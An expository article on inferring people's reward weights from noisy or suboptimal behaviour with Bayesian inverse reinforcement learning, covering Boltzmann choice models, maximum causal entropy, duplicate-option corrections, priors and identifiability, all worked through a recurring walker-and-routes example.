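# Inferring human reward parameters from noisy or suboptimal behaviour with Bayesian models

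## How can someone's goals be inferred from what they do?

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of working out what someone is trying to achieve from a record of what they do. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program receives a reward function (a rule that assigns numerical scores to situations and actions) and searches for behaviour that earns a high total score. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the behaviour and infers the reward function. The observed agent can be a driver, an animal or another program. People's goals are especially hard to infer because people make mistakes and care about things an observer may not have thought to measure.

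Bayesian versions of the method start with a probability for each possible value of the unknown numbers in a person's reward function, then update those probabilities using the person's choices. The result is a probability distribution over possible reward functions.

### States, actions and rewards

Most methods describe the person's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP), which Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call by far the most popular model in the field. An MDP has a set of states the person can be in and a set of actions they can take. A transition function T(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward function R(s, a) scores each action in each state. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that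 the next state depends only on the current state and action. In an MDP, the agent can always see which state it is in. This is a special case of a more general model in which the true state may be hidden (Murphy 2025, *Reinforcement Learning*). The general model is a better fit for people with false beliefs.

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. To judge an action, it is not enough to look at its immediate reward: nobody enjoys standing at a bus stop, and the point of going there lies in where the bus goes. The Q-value of an action takes this into account. It is the expected total of discounted reward from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards:

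Q\*(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) max Q\*(s′, a′),

where the sum runs over possible next states s′ and the maximum over the actions a′ available there. An optimal policy picks, in every state, an action whose Q-value is the highest.

The reward function itself could be a long list with a separate number for every state. It is usually more practical to build it from features, which are measurable aspects of an outcome:

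R(s, a) = θ₁φ₁(s, a) + θ₂φ₂(s, a) + … + θₖφₖ(s, a).

Each φ is a feature, and each θ is the weight the person puts on it. These weights are the reward parameters the observer wants to know. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses driving as an example. A driver trades off, among other things, following distance, speed, distance from pedestrians, and a slight preference for the middle lane. Abbeel and Ng say they can drive competently but could not confidently write down the weights, which is a good reason to infer the weights from driving instead of asking for them.

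### A walker with two routes

Consider a walker who can go home by a busy route of 2 km or a quiet route of 3 km. The reward for a route is

reward = −(length in km) − w × noise,

with noise equal to 1 on the busy route and 0 on the quiet one. An observer knows that w is either 0.5 or 2, and beforehand thinks the two equally likely. Since the weight on length stays fixed at −1, w has a plain meaning: it is the number of extra kilometres the walker would accept to escape the noise.

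| | Reward if w = 0.5 | Reward if w = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Busy route | −2.5 | −4 |
| Quiet route | −3 | −3 |

This decision process has only one decision, between two actions whose outcomes are certain. The Q-value of each route is therefore its reward, and discounting has no effect. The busy route is better when w is below 1, the quiet route is better when w is above 1, and the two are equally good when w = 1.

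### The inverse problem, and why it has too many answers

The computer scientist Stuart Russell posed the problem in 1998. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) repeats his formulation, in which an observer has measurements of an agent's behaviour over time in a variety of circumstances, measurements of what the agent senses, and a model of the environment, and must determine the reward function that the agent is optimising. Control theorists had studied a related problem earlier. Kalman had asked how to recover the objective behind a controller, and Boyd and colleagues solved the case of deterministic linear systems with quadratic costs in 1994.

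Two years after Russell's paper, Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, gave the problem its first mathematical treatment for MDPs. They characterised the whole set of reward functions that make a given policy optimal and found that the set is large, which they called degeneracy. The extreme case is a reward of zero everywhere. Every policy is then equally good, so this reward is consistent with anything the person does and can't be used to predict their behaviour.

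Excluding zero by hand does not help much, because any constant reward has the same defect. This is still a problem in practice. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) points out that a linear program constrained only to be consistent with the demonstrations may return a constant reward, depending on its objective or on how the solver breaks ties. The paper therefore picks, from the rewards that fit, the one under which the demonstrators most outperform a baseline policy assumed to be much worse. Ng and Russell (2000) similarly looked for the reward that best separates the observed policy from inferior ones.

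Such rules produce an answer, but the preference for a wide gap comes from the analyst, and the behaviour contains no evidence for it. Suppose the walker takes the quiet route and w could be any number from 0 to 10. The gap between the quiet route and the busy one is w − 1, so a rule that maximises the gap returns w = 10. But even if the walker never errs, the choice shows only that w is at least 1.

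Ambiguity also remains among non-degenerate rewards. Ramachandran and Amir give a small example in which an expert keeps returning to a state s₁. From there, the expert's chosen action leads back to s₁ with probability 0.4, and to s₂ or s₃ with probability 0.3 each. The expert might value s₁ itself, or might go there in order to reach s₂ or s₃, and all three explanations are reasonable. Some of this ambiguity would remain however long the observer watched, and which rewards remain indistinguishable depends on the setting.

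### Copying a skill and learning what someone wants

How much the ambiguity matters depends on how the inferred reward will be used. Ramachandran and Amir distinguish two tasks. In apprenticeship learning, the observer infers the reward function in order to behave as well as the expert. In reward learning, the reward itself is of interest, as when a psychologist models a person's motives or a poker program estimates how an opponent values money and certain hands.

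For copying, a wrong reward can be good enough. Abbeel and Ng proved this in a form that needs only a few lines. With a reward that is a weighted sum of features, the expected total reward of a policy π is θ · μ(π), where μ(π) lists the expected discounted total of each feature under that policy. Suppose a learner finds a policy whose feature totals lie within a distance ε of the expert's. Then for any weights θ of length at most 1,

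|θ · μ(learner) − θ · μ(expert)| ≤ ‖θ‖ ‖μ(learner) − μ(expert)‖ ≤ ε.

The learner thus does nearly as well as the expert, as measured by the expert's true reward, without knowing what that reward is. Abbeel and Ng state that their algorithm need not recover it.

The guarantee covers only the environment in which the learner matched the expert. In a different environment, errors in the weights can lead to worse choices. For example, suppose a guide chooses routes for a walker whose true w is 2, but estimates it at 1.1. On the original two routes the error is harmless, because the quiet route has the higher reward under either value. If a diversion then lengthens the quiet route to 3.5 km, the guide calculates a reward of −3.1 for the busy route and −3.5 for the quiet one, and so chooses the busy route, whose true reward is −4. A guide who had just memorised "take the quiet route" would have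 done better here, but only by luck, and would choose wrongly if the diversion made the quiet route longer than 4 km.

The usual argument for learning rewards, which Arora and Doshi make following Russell, is that slight changes in the environment can make a learned policy useless while the reward behind it still applies. This holds only if the learned reward is the right one, and a single environment may not be enough to identify it. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that, in the standard theoretical setting, demonstrations in one fixed MDP are consistent with a whole family of rewards, but demonstrations under as few as two sufficiently different sets of transition probabilities can resolve the ambiguity. In the walker example, this would mean observing which route the walker takes when the length of the quiet route changes.

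The two purposes also call for different measures of error. Arora and Doshi note two faults in using the distance between the estimated and true reward functions. Multiplying a reward by a positive constant, or adding a constant to it, changes the distance without changing the best policy. Also, two rewards that agree almost everywhere can lead to very different behaviour because of the few places where they differ. For copying, they recommend measuring the difference in value between the learned policy and the expert's policy, both under the true reward. This difference is zero whenever the two policies are equally good, even if they choose different actions. It can be calculated only in tests where the experimenter knows the true reward, and it would have shown no error for the guide with w = 1.1 until the day of the diversion.

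### Bayes' rule for rewards

Ramachandran and Amir's proposal was to stop forcing the problem to yield one reward function. There is usually too little information for that, they argued, and a probability distribution can represent what remains uncertain. Write D for the demonstrations, the recorded states and actions. Bayes' rule then gives

p(θ | D) = p(D | θ) p(θ) / p(D).

The prior p(θ) is the probability of each candidate θ before the data are observed. The likelihood p(D | θ) is the probability that a person with weights θ would have behaved as recorded. Multiplying the two and dividing by p(D), so that the probabilities add to one, gives the posterior p(θ | D). Current work such as *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still starts from this rule but changes the computation.

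The likelihood breaks into simple pieces. The probability of a sequence of states and actions is a product with two factors per step, one for the person's choice of action and one for the environment's response. The environment's response to a given action is the same whatever the person wants, so those factors cancel when Bayes' rule compares one θ with another. What remains is the product of the action probabilities:

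p(θ | D) ∝ p(θ) × p(a₁ | s₁, θ) × p(a₂ | s₂, θ) × … × p(aₙ | sₙ, θ).

The transitions still matter because they help determine the Q-values used to calculate the action probabilities. Ramachandran and Amir needed two assumptions to write the likelihood as a product of this kind and tie it to the reward. The first is that the expert is trying to maximise reward, rather than trying out actions to see what happens. The second is that the expert's policy stays the same over time, which rules out someone still learning the task.

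For the walker, it is easiest to work with the ratio of the two probabilities. The ratio of w = 2 to w = 0.5 starts at 1. After the walker takes the quiet route, Bayes' rule multiplies it by

p(quiet | w = 2) / p(quiet | w = 0.5).

Someone who would walk an extra 2 km to avoid noise is more likely to choose the quiet route than someone who would walk only an extra half kilometre. The ratio therefore rises above 1, so the choice is evidence for w = 2. How far the ratio rises depends on how reliably the walker picks the better route.

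How to use the posterior again depends on the purpose. The posterior mean is the estimate of the reward with the smallest expected squared error. Before the walker makes any choice, that mean is w = 1.25, which the observer knows is false. When the candidate values lie in separate clumps, a single number is a poor summary, and it is better to report the full distribution.

Yet 1.25 is the right value of w to use when choosing a route on the walker's behalf. With w = 1.25, the busy route scores −3.25 and the quiet route −3, so the quiet route is better. Calculating the average losses directly gives the same answer, since the quiet route falls short of the best choice by 0.25 on average and the busy route by 0.5. Ramachandran and Amir prove the general result. For a fixed policy, expected total reward is a linear function of the reward function, so evaluating the policy under each possible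 reward and then averaging gives the same result as evaluating it under the average reward. The best policy for the mean reward is therefore the best policy on average. They state the theorem for a family of ways to combine losses across states, but their proof supports it only for the plain sum. A measure such as the largest loss in any state depends on which losses occur together, and this can't be determined from the mean reward.

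The mean is also not enough for a cautious decision-maker. Suppose the observer gave w = 0.5 a probability of 70%. The mean would be 0.95, and the busy route would score slightly higher than the quiet one, at −2.95 compared with −3. A guide who cared most about bad outcomes would still choose the quiet route, because it never scores below −3 while the busy one might score −4. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* allows this caution by letting the learner optimise a risk-averse criterion instead of the average. It also uses the spread of the posterior to choose where the next demonstration should begin to reduce uncertainty most.

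In 2007, Ramachandran and Amir tested separately how accurately their method recovered rewards and how good its policies were. They generated random MDPs with between 10 and 1,000 states and simulated two imperfect agents, one that had not finished learning its task and one that planned only a limited number of steps ahead. Their method estimated the true rewards more accurately than Ng and Russell's algorithm did, and its policies had lower loss. Because the agents were simulated and had simple faults, the results provide little evidence about people.

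The observer has to allow for imperfect agents, because Bayes' rule can fail if they are assumed to be perfectly rational. A perfectly rational walker with w = 0.5 would never take the quiet route, and one with w = 2 always would. A single walk along the quiet route therefore reduces the probability of w = 0.5 to zero. If it rains the next day and the walker takes the shorter, busy route, w = 2 is ruled out too. Both candidates now have a likelihood of zero, so p(D) is also zero, and applying Bayes' rule means dividing zero by zero. Ramachandran and Amir avoided this by making better actions more probable without making worse ones impossible.

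## How does the model allow for choices that are not the best ones?

The rule Ramachandran and Amir used is now the standard behavioural model, meaning the assumed rule that links a person's reward to the probability of what they do. It is called the Boltzmann model, after a distribution in statistical physics. If a person chooses from a set of options, the probability of option c is

p(c | θ) = exp(β × value of c) / Σ exp(β × value of c′),

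where the sum, known as the partition function, runs over every available option c′ and makes the probabilities add to one. In a Markov decision process, the value of an action is its Q-value. The rationality parameter β sets how reliably the person picks better options. At β = 0 all options are equally probable, and as β goes to infinity the best option takes all the probability.

With two options, only the difference between their values matters. For the walker,

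p(quiet | w) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(w − 1))),

because the quiet route is better by w − 1. The observer starts with equal probabilities for w = 0.5 and w = 2, then sees one walk along the quiet route.

| | p(quiet) if w = 0.5 | p(quiet) if w = 2 | Probability of w = 2 after the walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| β = 1 | 0.378 | 0.731 | 0.66 |
| β = 5 | 0.076 | 0.993 | 0.93 |

The same walk is worth nothing as evidence if the walker chooses at random, and a good deal if the walker rarely errs.

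The model also gives an answer for the pair of walks, one along the quiet route and one along the busy route, for which Bayes' rule gave none when the walker was assumed to be perfectly rational. The probability of w = 2 after both walks is 0.46 with β = 1 and 0.09 with β = 5. Both values are below one half because one of the walks must have been a mistake, and that mistake would have reduced the walker's reward by 1 if w = 2 but only by 0.5 if w = 0.5. In the Boltzmann model, larger mistakes are less likely than smaller ones, especially when β is high.

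### Reliability and the scale of the reward

How would an observer know β? Choices alone cannot separate it from the size of the weights. Multiplying every weight by a positive constant k multiplies every Q-value by k, and

β × θ = (β/k) × (kθ),

so doubling the weights and halving β leaves the probability of every possible behaviour unchanged. Someone who cares a great deal and chooses carelessly looks exactly like someone who cares half as much and chooses twice as reliably. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out the related fact that rescaling the reward, which makes no difference to a perfect agent, does matter when the noise is held fixed, since larger rewards then mean fewer errors.

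The analyst therefore has to fix the scale by convention. The walker example fixes the weight on length. The other usual convention is to fix the norm of θ, its magnitude as a vector. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) did this for an experiment with three weights by searching only the surface of a sphere of radius 1. They treated people's feedback in that experiment as free of error, so the scale had no effect on behaviour.

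Fixing one weight gives β a definite meaning, but the observer still needs varied data to learn it. If the quiet route is d kilometres longer than the busy one, the logarithm of p(quiet)/p(busy) is β(w − d). On the original routes d is 1, so if this logarithm equals 1, the walker could have w = 2 and β = 1, or w = 1.5 and β = 2. The observer can distinguish these cases by watching the walker choose at several values of d, because w is the value of d at which the walker chooses both routes equally often, and β is the rate at which the logarithm falls as d increases. Many studies assume a value for β, though estimating it can also help to reveal behaviour that no candidate reward explains.

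### Why an exponential?

Many other formulas would also make better options more probable. Researchers have derived this one from several different accounts of how people choose, and not all of those accounts justify the same uses of it.

The oldest comes from the study of choice in psychology and economics. In 1959 Luce proposed as an axiom that the ratio between two options' probabilities does not depend on what else is on offer, a property known as independence of irrelevant alternatives. It follows that each option has some positive desirability and that people choose in proportion to it. The axiom does not say how desirability depends on reward, and the Boltzmann model takes it to be exp(β × reward). McFadden reached the same formula in 1974 from random errors, as *Clone-Invariant Choice Heads* (2026) recounts. Suppose the person adds a random error ε to β times the value of each option,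 then takes the option with the highest total. Let the errors be independent, each with a Gumbel distribution, for which the probability that ε is below x is exp(−e⁻ˣ). Now define, for each option,

T = exp(−(β × value + ε)).

The option with the highest total has the smallest T. With Gumbel errors, T has the same distribution as the waiting time for a random event that occurs at a rate of exp(β × value). If several such events are independent, the chance that one of them happens first is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates, which is the Boltzmann formula.

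The errors in this derivation can be slips of judgement or things the person cares about that the observer has not measured. The mathematics is the same in both cases, though only the slips are mistakes. The assumptions that matter most are that errors on different options are independent and have the same spread. The Gumbel distribution is mostly a convenience, because normally distributed errors lead to a different formula with no simple closed form. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that the Boltzmann model is not the only plausible account of noisy choice.

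Jeon and colleagues model a person who settles for good enough. They assume only that the person's average reward falls short of the best available by a given amount, and they choose the probabilities with the highest entropy that satisfy this condition. Entropy, −Σ p log p, measures how spread out a distribution is, so maximising it avoids favouring any option more than the condition requires. Maximising entropy with a fixed average reward makes log p equal to β × reward plus a constant, so p is again proportional to exp(β × reward). A larger shortfall means a smaller β.

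Jeon and colleagues conclude that Boltzmann rationality and settling for good enough are equivalent. This is true within a single choice problem, but it doesn't justify using one β for every candidate reward. At β = 1 and w = 2, the walker's average shortfall is 0.27. If w were 0.5 instead, choosing at random would give an average shortfall of only 0.25, so a walker with a shortfall of 0.27 would have to prefer the worse route, with β at about −0.3. An observer who holds β fixed while comparing values of w is assuming that the shortfall varies with w, but the derivation would equally allow a fixed shortfall and a varying β.

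A different idea is that thinking is costly. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, describe a person who begins with a habit p₀, the probabilities of choosing each option before any deliberation, and moves away from it when the gain is worth the effort. They assume that the cost of a change depends on probabilities alone and that costs add up over successive steps, which forces the cost to be logarithmic. The person then chooses p to maximise

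Σ p × value − (1/β) Σ p log(p/p₀).

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much p differs from p₀. The solution is p ∝ p₀ × exp(β × value), which reduces to the Boltzmann model when p₀ is uniform, meaning the person has no habits.

Habits can greatly affect what an observer infers from a choice. Suppose a walker would, before thinking, choose the busy route 90% of the time. With β = 1, this walker takes the quiet route with probability 0.23 if w = 2 and 0.06 if w = 0.5. Seeing the walker take the busy route once then lowers the probability of w = 2 only from 0.5 to 0.45, because the walker would probably take that route under either value of w. An observer who didn't know about the habit would lower it to 0.30.

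Ortega and Braun raise an old objection to their own kind of theory, that working out the best amount of thought is a harder problem than the original choice. They answer that the person does not work it out, but samples options at random until time or patience runs out and keeps the best one found. Only the observer describes the result as a trade-off. They prove that the gap between this process and the Boltzmann formula shrinks exponentially as the number of samples, which corresponds to β, grows. But with many samples both are nearly certain to give the best option, and with few they can differ. For example, a walker who draws twice at random, with replacement, from two routes finds the better one three times in four, however much better it is, whereas in the Boltzmann model the probability of choosing it always depends on the size of the difference.

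None of these arguments applies to errors in a consistent direction, such as the loss aversion and framing effects that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite in criticising the model.

### Noise in each action or in the whole route

A model can apply noise to each action, such as each turning on a journey, or once, to the choice of a complete route. Ramachandran and Amir apply it to each action. Each term in their likelihood is proportional to exp(β Q\*(s, a)), where Q\* is calculated as if all later actions will be perfect, even though the model allows for errors in those too. Cundy and Filan (2018), in *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a version that removes this inconsistency by computing Q-values for a person who will keep making errors at the same rate. Such a walker knows that they sometimes miss a turning, so they avoid routes on which missing one would have serious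 consequences. More than one policy can satisfy this definition, although Cundy and Filan had no trouble with that in practice.

The alternative is to assign probabilities to complete trajectories. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008), Ziebart, Maas and colleagues gave a path ζ the probability

p(ζ | θ) ∝ exp(θ · f(ζ)),

where f(ζ) lists the total of each feature along the path and the weights absorb β. They too relied on maximum entropy. Many distributions over paths have the same average feature totals as the demonstrations, and this is the most spread-out one. The weights that match the totals are also the ones that make the demonstrations most probable. Ziebart and colleagues stopped at this single best estimate, but the same formula can serve as a likelihood in Bayes' rule.

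Ziebart and colleagues illustrate the difference between the trajectory-level and action-level models with three equally good paths from A to B. One path is separate from the start, while the other two share a first stretch and then divide. The trajectory-level model gives each path probability 1/3. The action-level model gives the separate path 1/2 and the others 1/4 each, because the walker first chooses between two equally good directions. They see two defects in the action-level model, namely that its probabilities can change when the same paths are walked in reverse and that the best policy is not always the most probable one.

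They compared the two models on GPS records from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, covering more than 100,000 miles. On trips held back for testing, the trajectory-level model's most probable route matched 78.8% of the distance driven, against 77.3% for the action-level model. The geometric mean of the probabilities it assigned to those trips was also almost three times as high. The gain in predicting routes was small, and a road network is a favourable setting because a driver's actions have predictable results.

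When outcomes are random, the trajectory-level formula can go badly wrong. Suppose a walker can take a sure route with reward −3, or a shortcut that has a reward of −1 half the time and −9 the other half. The shortcut averages −5, so with β = 1 an action-level walker takes it with probability

e⁻⁵ / (e⁻⁵ + e⁻³) = 0.12.

For random outcomes, Ziebart and colleagues multiplied exp(θ · f(ζ)) by the transition probabilities along the path. The shortcut then has a total weight of ½e⁻¹ + ½e⁻⁹ = 0.184, against e⁻³ = 0.050 for the sure route, so the walker takes the shortcut with probability 0.79. Nearly all of the shortcut's weight comes from the lucky outcome, so the formula implies that a walker who takes it is lucky more than 99.9% of the time. No policy could achieve this when the true chance is one half. Gleave and Toyer describe the error as letting the agent choose the outcome it wants for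 a small logarithmic penalty.

Ziebart and colleagues offered the formula as an approximation for when randomness has little effect on behaviour. Snoswell, Singh and Ye later derived it rigorously in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Among the distributions over trajectories with the right feature totals, the formula gives the one closest in Kullback–Leibler divergence to the environment's transition probabilities. The derivation does not change the formula, so the shortcut's probability is still 0.79.

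The repair lies in choosing a different entropy to maximise. The entropy of a whole trajectory has one part that comes from the person's actions and another that comes from the environment's randomness. Maximising the total therefore favours actions with unpredictable results, an effect that *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) calls "bonus entropy". Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, proposed counting only the actions, each conditioned on what had already happened when the person took it. Gleave and Toyer derive the resulting policy, which replaces the maximum in the usual definition of a Q-value with a softer function:

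V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s, a)),

Q(s, a) = θ · φ(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′),

p(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)).

The first sum runs over actions and the second over possible next states. The model now averages over outcomes inside Q, before the exponential, so a possible lucky outcome no longer masks the effect of a disastrous one. The shortcut has a Q-value of −5 and a probability of 0.12. When outcomes are certain, the causal version matches the trajectory-level model exactly. In the three-path example, the point where two paths divide has an extra value of log 2 because there are two ways to continue, so each path again has a probability of one third.

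| | Three equally good paths | Probability of the risky shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Action-level, exp(βQ\*) | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | 0.12 |
| Trajectory-level | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.79 |
| Maximum causal entropy | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.12 |

In 2022, Gleave and Toyer called maximum causal entropy the most popular formulation of inverse reinforcement learning, and it is still used. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026), for instance, applies it to the behaviour of very large populations.

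### Options that are nearly the same

Whether equal thirds is the better answer depends on what the three paths are. If the two that share a stretch differ only in which side of a hedge they pass, most walkers would see two alternatives, not three. The economist Gérard Debreu raised a problem of this kind in a 1960 review of Luce's work. Luce's axiom requires that adding a near-duplicate of one option take probability from all the others in proportion to their existing probabilities, and Debreu argued that it should not.

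Suppose the council opens a second busy route, identical to the first in length and noise. With β = 1 and w = 2, the probability of the quiet route drops from 0.73 to

e⁻³ / (e⁻³ + 2e⁻⁴) = 0.58,

and with w = 0.5 it drops from 0.38 to 0.23. The walker then takes the quiet route, and the probability of w = 2 rises to 0.71, where before it rose to 0.66. Nothing the walker cares about has changed. The model treats the quiet route as having beaten two rivals, and with ever more copies of the busy route the figure would climb towards 0.82.

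The Boltzmann model obeys independence of irrelevant alternatives, although Cundy and Filan write that it violates the principle. Obeying it causes the model's problem with duplicate routes. In McFadden's terms, the model gives each busy route an independent error, so each one adds another chance that a busy route is chosen. That may be reasonable for two separate roads with their own attractions, but real duplicates would share their errors.

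For routes through continuous space, near-duplicates are unavoidable, since any path can be shifted slightly to make another. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, proposed dividing each option's weight by a measure of how crowded its neighbourhood is:

p(ξ) ∝ exp(reward of ξ) / Σ s(ξ, ξ′).

Here ξ is a trajectory, and s(ξ, ξ′) is its similarity to each available trajectory ξ′, including itself. The similarity is highest when two trajectories have the same features and falls smoothly as their features become more different. If the similarity is 1 for identical routes and 0 for the others, the weight of each of the two busy routes is halved. Together they count as one route, and the walker's probabilities return to 0.73 and 0.66. Ortega and Braun's formula can produce the same result if the habit p₀ divides one route's share between the copies.

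Bobu and colleagues tested the idea on people recruited online, who chose paths around an obstacle on a grid. When there was one good path on the left and one on the right, 47.5% of participants went left. Other participants saw the same left path but three paths on the right that were similar to each other. The Boltzmann model predicted that 23% of this group would go left, LESS predicted no change, and 41% actually did. With 37 participants in that condition, the standard error is about 8 percentage points, so the result is strong evidence against the Boltzmann prediction but doesn't rule out a modest effect of the extra paths. People also favoured one of the three right-hand paths, which neither model predicted.

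The Boltzmann model therefore infers too little from a demonstration in a crowded region and too much from one in a sparse region. A robot arm has too many possible trajectories to add up, so programs estimate the partition function from a sample, and the choice of sample can change which regions look crowded and therefore the posterior. Bobu and colleagues measured this effect with 12 people who guided an arm carrying a mug. When the task was to keep the mug away from a laptop, posteriors from a single demonstration varied less under LESS than under the Boltzmann model with samples of 10, 30 or 100 trajectories, but not with 300. When they pooled all 12 demonstrations, the posteriors varied more under LESS. The true reward was unknown, so the experiment could measure how consistent the posteriors were but not how accurate.

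Someone also has to decide what counts as similar. LESS measures similarity using the robot's features, which may miss a difference that a person sees. *Clone-Invariant Choice Heads* takes a related approach for machine-learning models that choose among options, and estimates redundancy from the model's internal representations of those options. The correction is exact only if duplicates have identical representations.

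### Comparisons, corrections and stated rewards

Demonstrations are one of several kinds of choice that carry information about a reward. Jeon and colleagues propose treating them all in the same way, as reward-rational choices. The analyst specifies the options the person had and a rule, called a grounding, that maps each option to a robot behaviour. The probability that the person chooses an option is then proportional to exp(β × expected reward of that behaviour).

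In the simplest case, a comparison, the person sees two trajectories and picks one, and the formula is the same as in the two-route calculation. Much of the work on training AI systems from human preferences uses the same model. For a physical correction, such as pushing a robot arm away from a table, the options are all the pushes the person could have given, and each push stands for the original trajectory smoothly bent to pass through the new position. Switching a robot off is a choice between letting it carry on and having it stay where it is.

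The observer can treat even an explicitly stated reward function as evidence about the true one, without assuming it is correct. The options are the reward functions the designer could have written down, and each represents the behaviour it produces in the situations the designer had in mind. Suppose a walker programs a route planner for the two original routes and can enter either 0.5 or 1.5 for w. Entering 1.5 makes the planner choose the quiet route, so with β = 1 it raises the probability of w = 2 to 0.66, just as walking the quiet route would, but it is not evidence that w is 1.5.

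Duplicate options are a problem here too. If the planner also accepted 2.5 and 3.5, three of the four settings would lead to the quiet route, and entering 1.5 would raise the probability of w = 2 only to 0.58. The inference depends on which options the analyst lists, though the person never sees a list. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that an implicit set of options is risky because the observer may get it wrong.

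A common formula makes it possible to combine different kinds of evidence. If the observations are independent given the reward, their likelihoods multiply, each with its own β. In simulated grid worlds, Jeon and colleagues let a program choose at each step whether to ask for a demonstration or a comparison. Demonstrations were more useful at first, when little was known about the reward, and comparisons were better for refining the estimate later. The simulated people made no errors. With real people, the relative values of β would also matter, because they determine how much weight a careless demonstration gets relative to a careful comparison.

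## What does the prior contribute?

So far the observer has given w = 0.5 and w = 2 equal probability before seeing the walker do anything. Another observer might think that few people dislike noise so strongly, and start with a probability of 0.1 for w = 2. With β = 1, one walk along the quiet route multiplies the odds on w = 2 by 0.731/0.378 = 1.94. The second observer's probability for w = 2 then rises from 0.1 to 0.18, and the first observer's from 0.5 to 0.66. After ten quiet walks in a row, the two nearly agree, with the second at 0.99 and the first at 0.999.

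A real walker would be less consistent. Someone with w = 2 and β = 1 takes the quiet route 73% of the time, and each busy walk divides the odds on w = 2 by 2.3. On average, a walk still adds 0.26 to the log odds. The sceptical prior subtracts log 9 = 2.2 once, so about nine typical walks offset it. A prior of one in a million would take about 54 walks to offset. The prior's effect on the log odds is fixed while the effect of the data keeps growing, so enough data usually make the prior irrelevant.

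This fails if the prior gives the true value a probability of zero. An observer who considers only 0.5 and 2 can never conclude that w is 1.2, because Bayes' rule multiplies the likelihood of 1.2 by its prior probability, which is zero. It also fails if two rewards assign the same probability to everything the person could do. Their likelihoods then cancel, so the ratio of their posterior probabilities equals the ratio of their prior probabilities. The trade-off between β and the size of the weights is one example, and there are others even when β is known.

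### Different rewards, same behaviour

To see them, let the reward depend on the next state as well, as R(s, a, s′). Now pick any number Φ(s) for each state and define

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

This change is potential shaping, which Ng and colleagues introduced in 1999. Along any path, the γΦ(s′) added at one step cancels the discounted Φ(s′) subtracted at the next, leaving only −Φ of the starting state. All Q-values in a state therefore shift by the same amount. Boltzmann probabilities depend only on differences between Q-values in the same state, so they do not change.

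Take a person who is either at home or in a park and decides every hour whether to stay or move. Let γ = 0.5 and β = 1. Each row of this table is a possible reward function.

| | Stay home | Go to park | Stay in park | Go home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoys each hour that ends in the park | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Enjoys arriving, hates leaving | 0 | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Peak of a Gaussian prior | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | −0.2 |
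| Peak of a Laplace prior | −0.67 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |

The second row comes from the first by setting Φ to 2 in the park and 0 at home. In all four rows, the better action is worth exactly 1 more than the other in both states, so the person takes it 73% of the time, and no amount of observation would distinguish the rows. If the observer initially thought the first motive was 70% likely and the second 30%, those probabilities would stay the same.

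The last two rows show the rewards that two common priors would pick from the family that fits. Both priors treat the four rewards as independent and centred on zero. The Gaussian prior penalises squares and spreads the reward over all four moves, while the Laplace prior penalises absolute values and sets two of the rewards to zero. Both choices come from the priors rather than from evidence about the person.

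The other change that doesn't affect behaviour is redistribution over next states, which moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the average fixed. If rain turns a person back on half of their trips to the park, a reward of 1 for setting out, whatever happens, has the same average as a reward of 2 for arriving and 0 for getting turned back, so we can't tell from their behaviour whether they like the walk or the park.

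In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) proved that this list is complete, meaning that two rewards give the same Boltzmann policy exactly when shaping and redistribution turn one into the other. The same holds for maximum causal entropy. If the person follows one of these models and the inferred reward is used in the same environment, the ambiguity is harmless, because all the rewards that fit rank every policy in the same order.

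A perfectly rational person would reveal less. However often a perfect walker took the quiet route, the prior would still decide between all the values of w above 1. If the walker is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, an observer can work out from the 73% that w is 2, because the frequency of mistakes shows how much worse the mistaken choice is. Skalse and Abate show that the optimal actions alone do not determine the ranking of policies in general, except when there is one state with two actions. The extra information from mistakes depends on the assumption that they follow the Boltzmann formula.

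The ambiguity does matter in a new environment. Shaping stays harmless if the transition probabilities change, but redistribution does not. If the weather improves and the person arrives 90% of the time, setting out is still worth 1 to someone who likes the walk, but 1.8 to someone who likes the park. Skalse and Abate prove something stronger and rather surprising. However small the change in transition probabilities, the rewards that fit the old behaviour include pairs that are as far apart in the new environment as their measure of distance allows. (A change of discount factor has a similar effect through shaping.)

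The reason is that rewards can be redistributed by any amount. Arriving could be worth 1,000 and getting turned back −998, or the reverse, and the average reward is 1 in either case when the two outcomes are equally likely. If the chance of arriving rises to 51%, the averages become about 21 and −19. A prior that makes such large rewards improbable gives these extreme cases little weight, so the theorem is less discouraging for a Bayesian than it looks. Any confidence about the new environment then comes partly from the prior.

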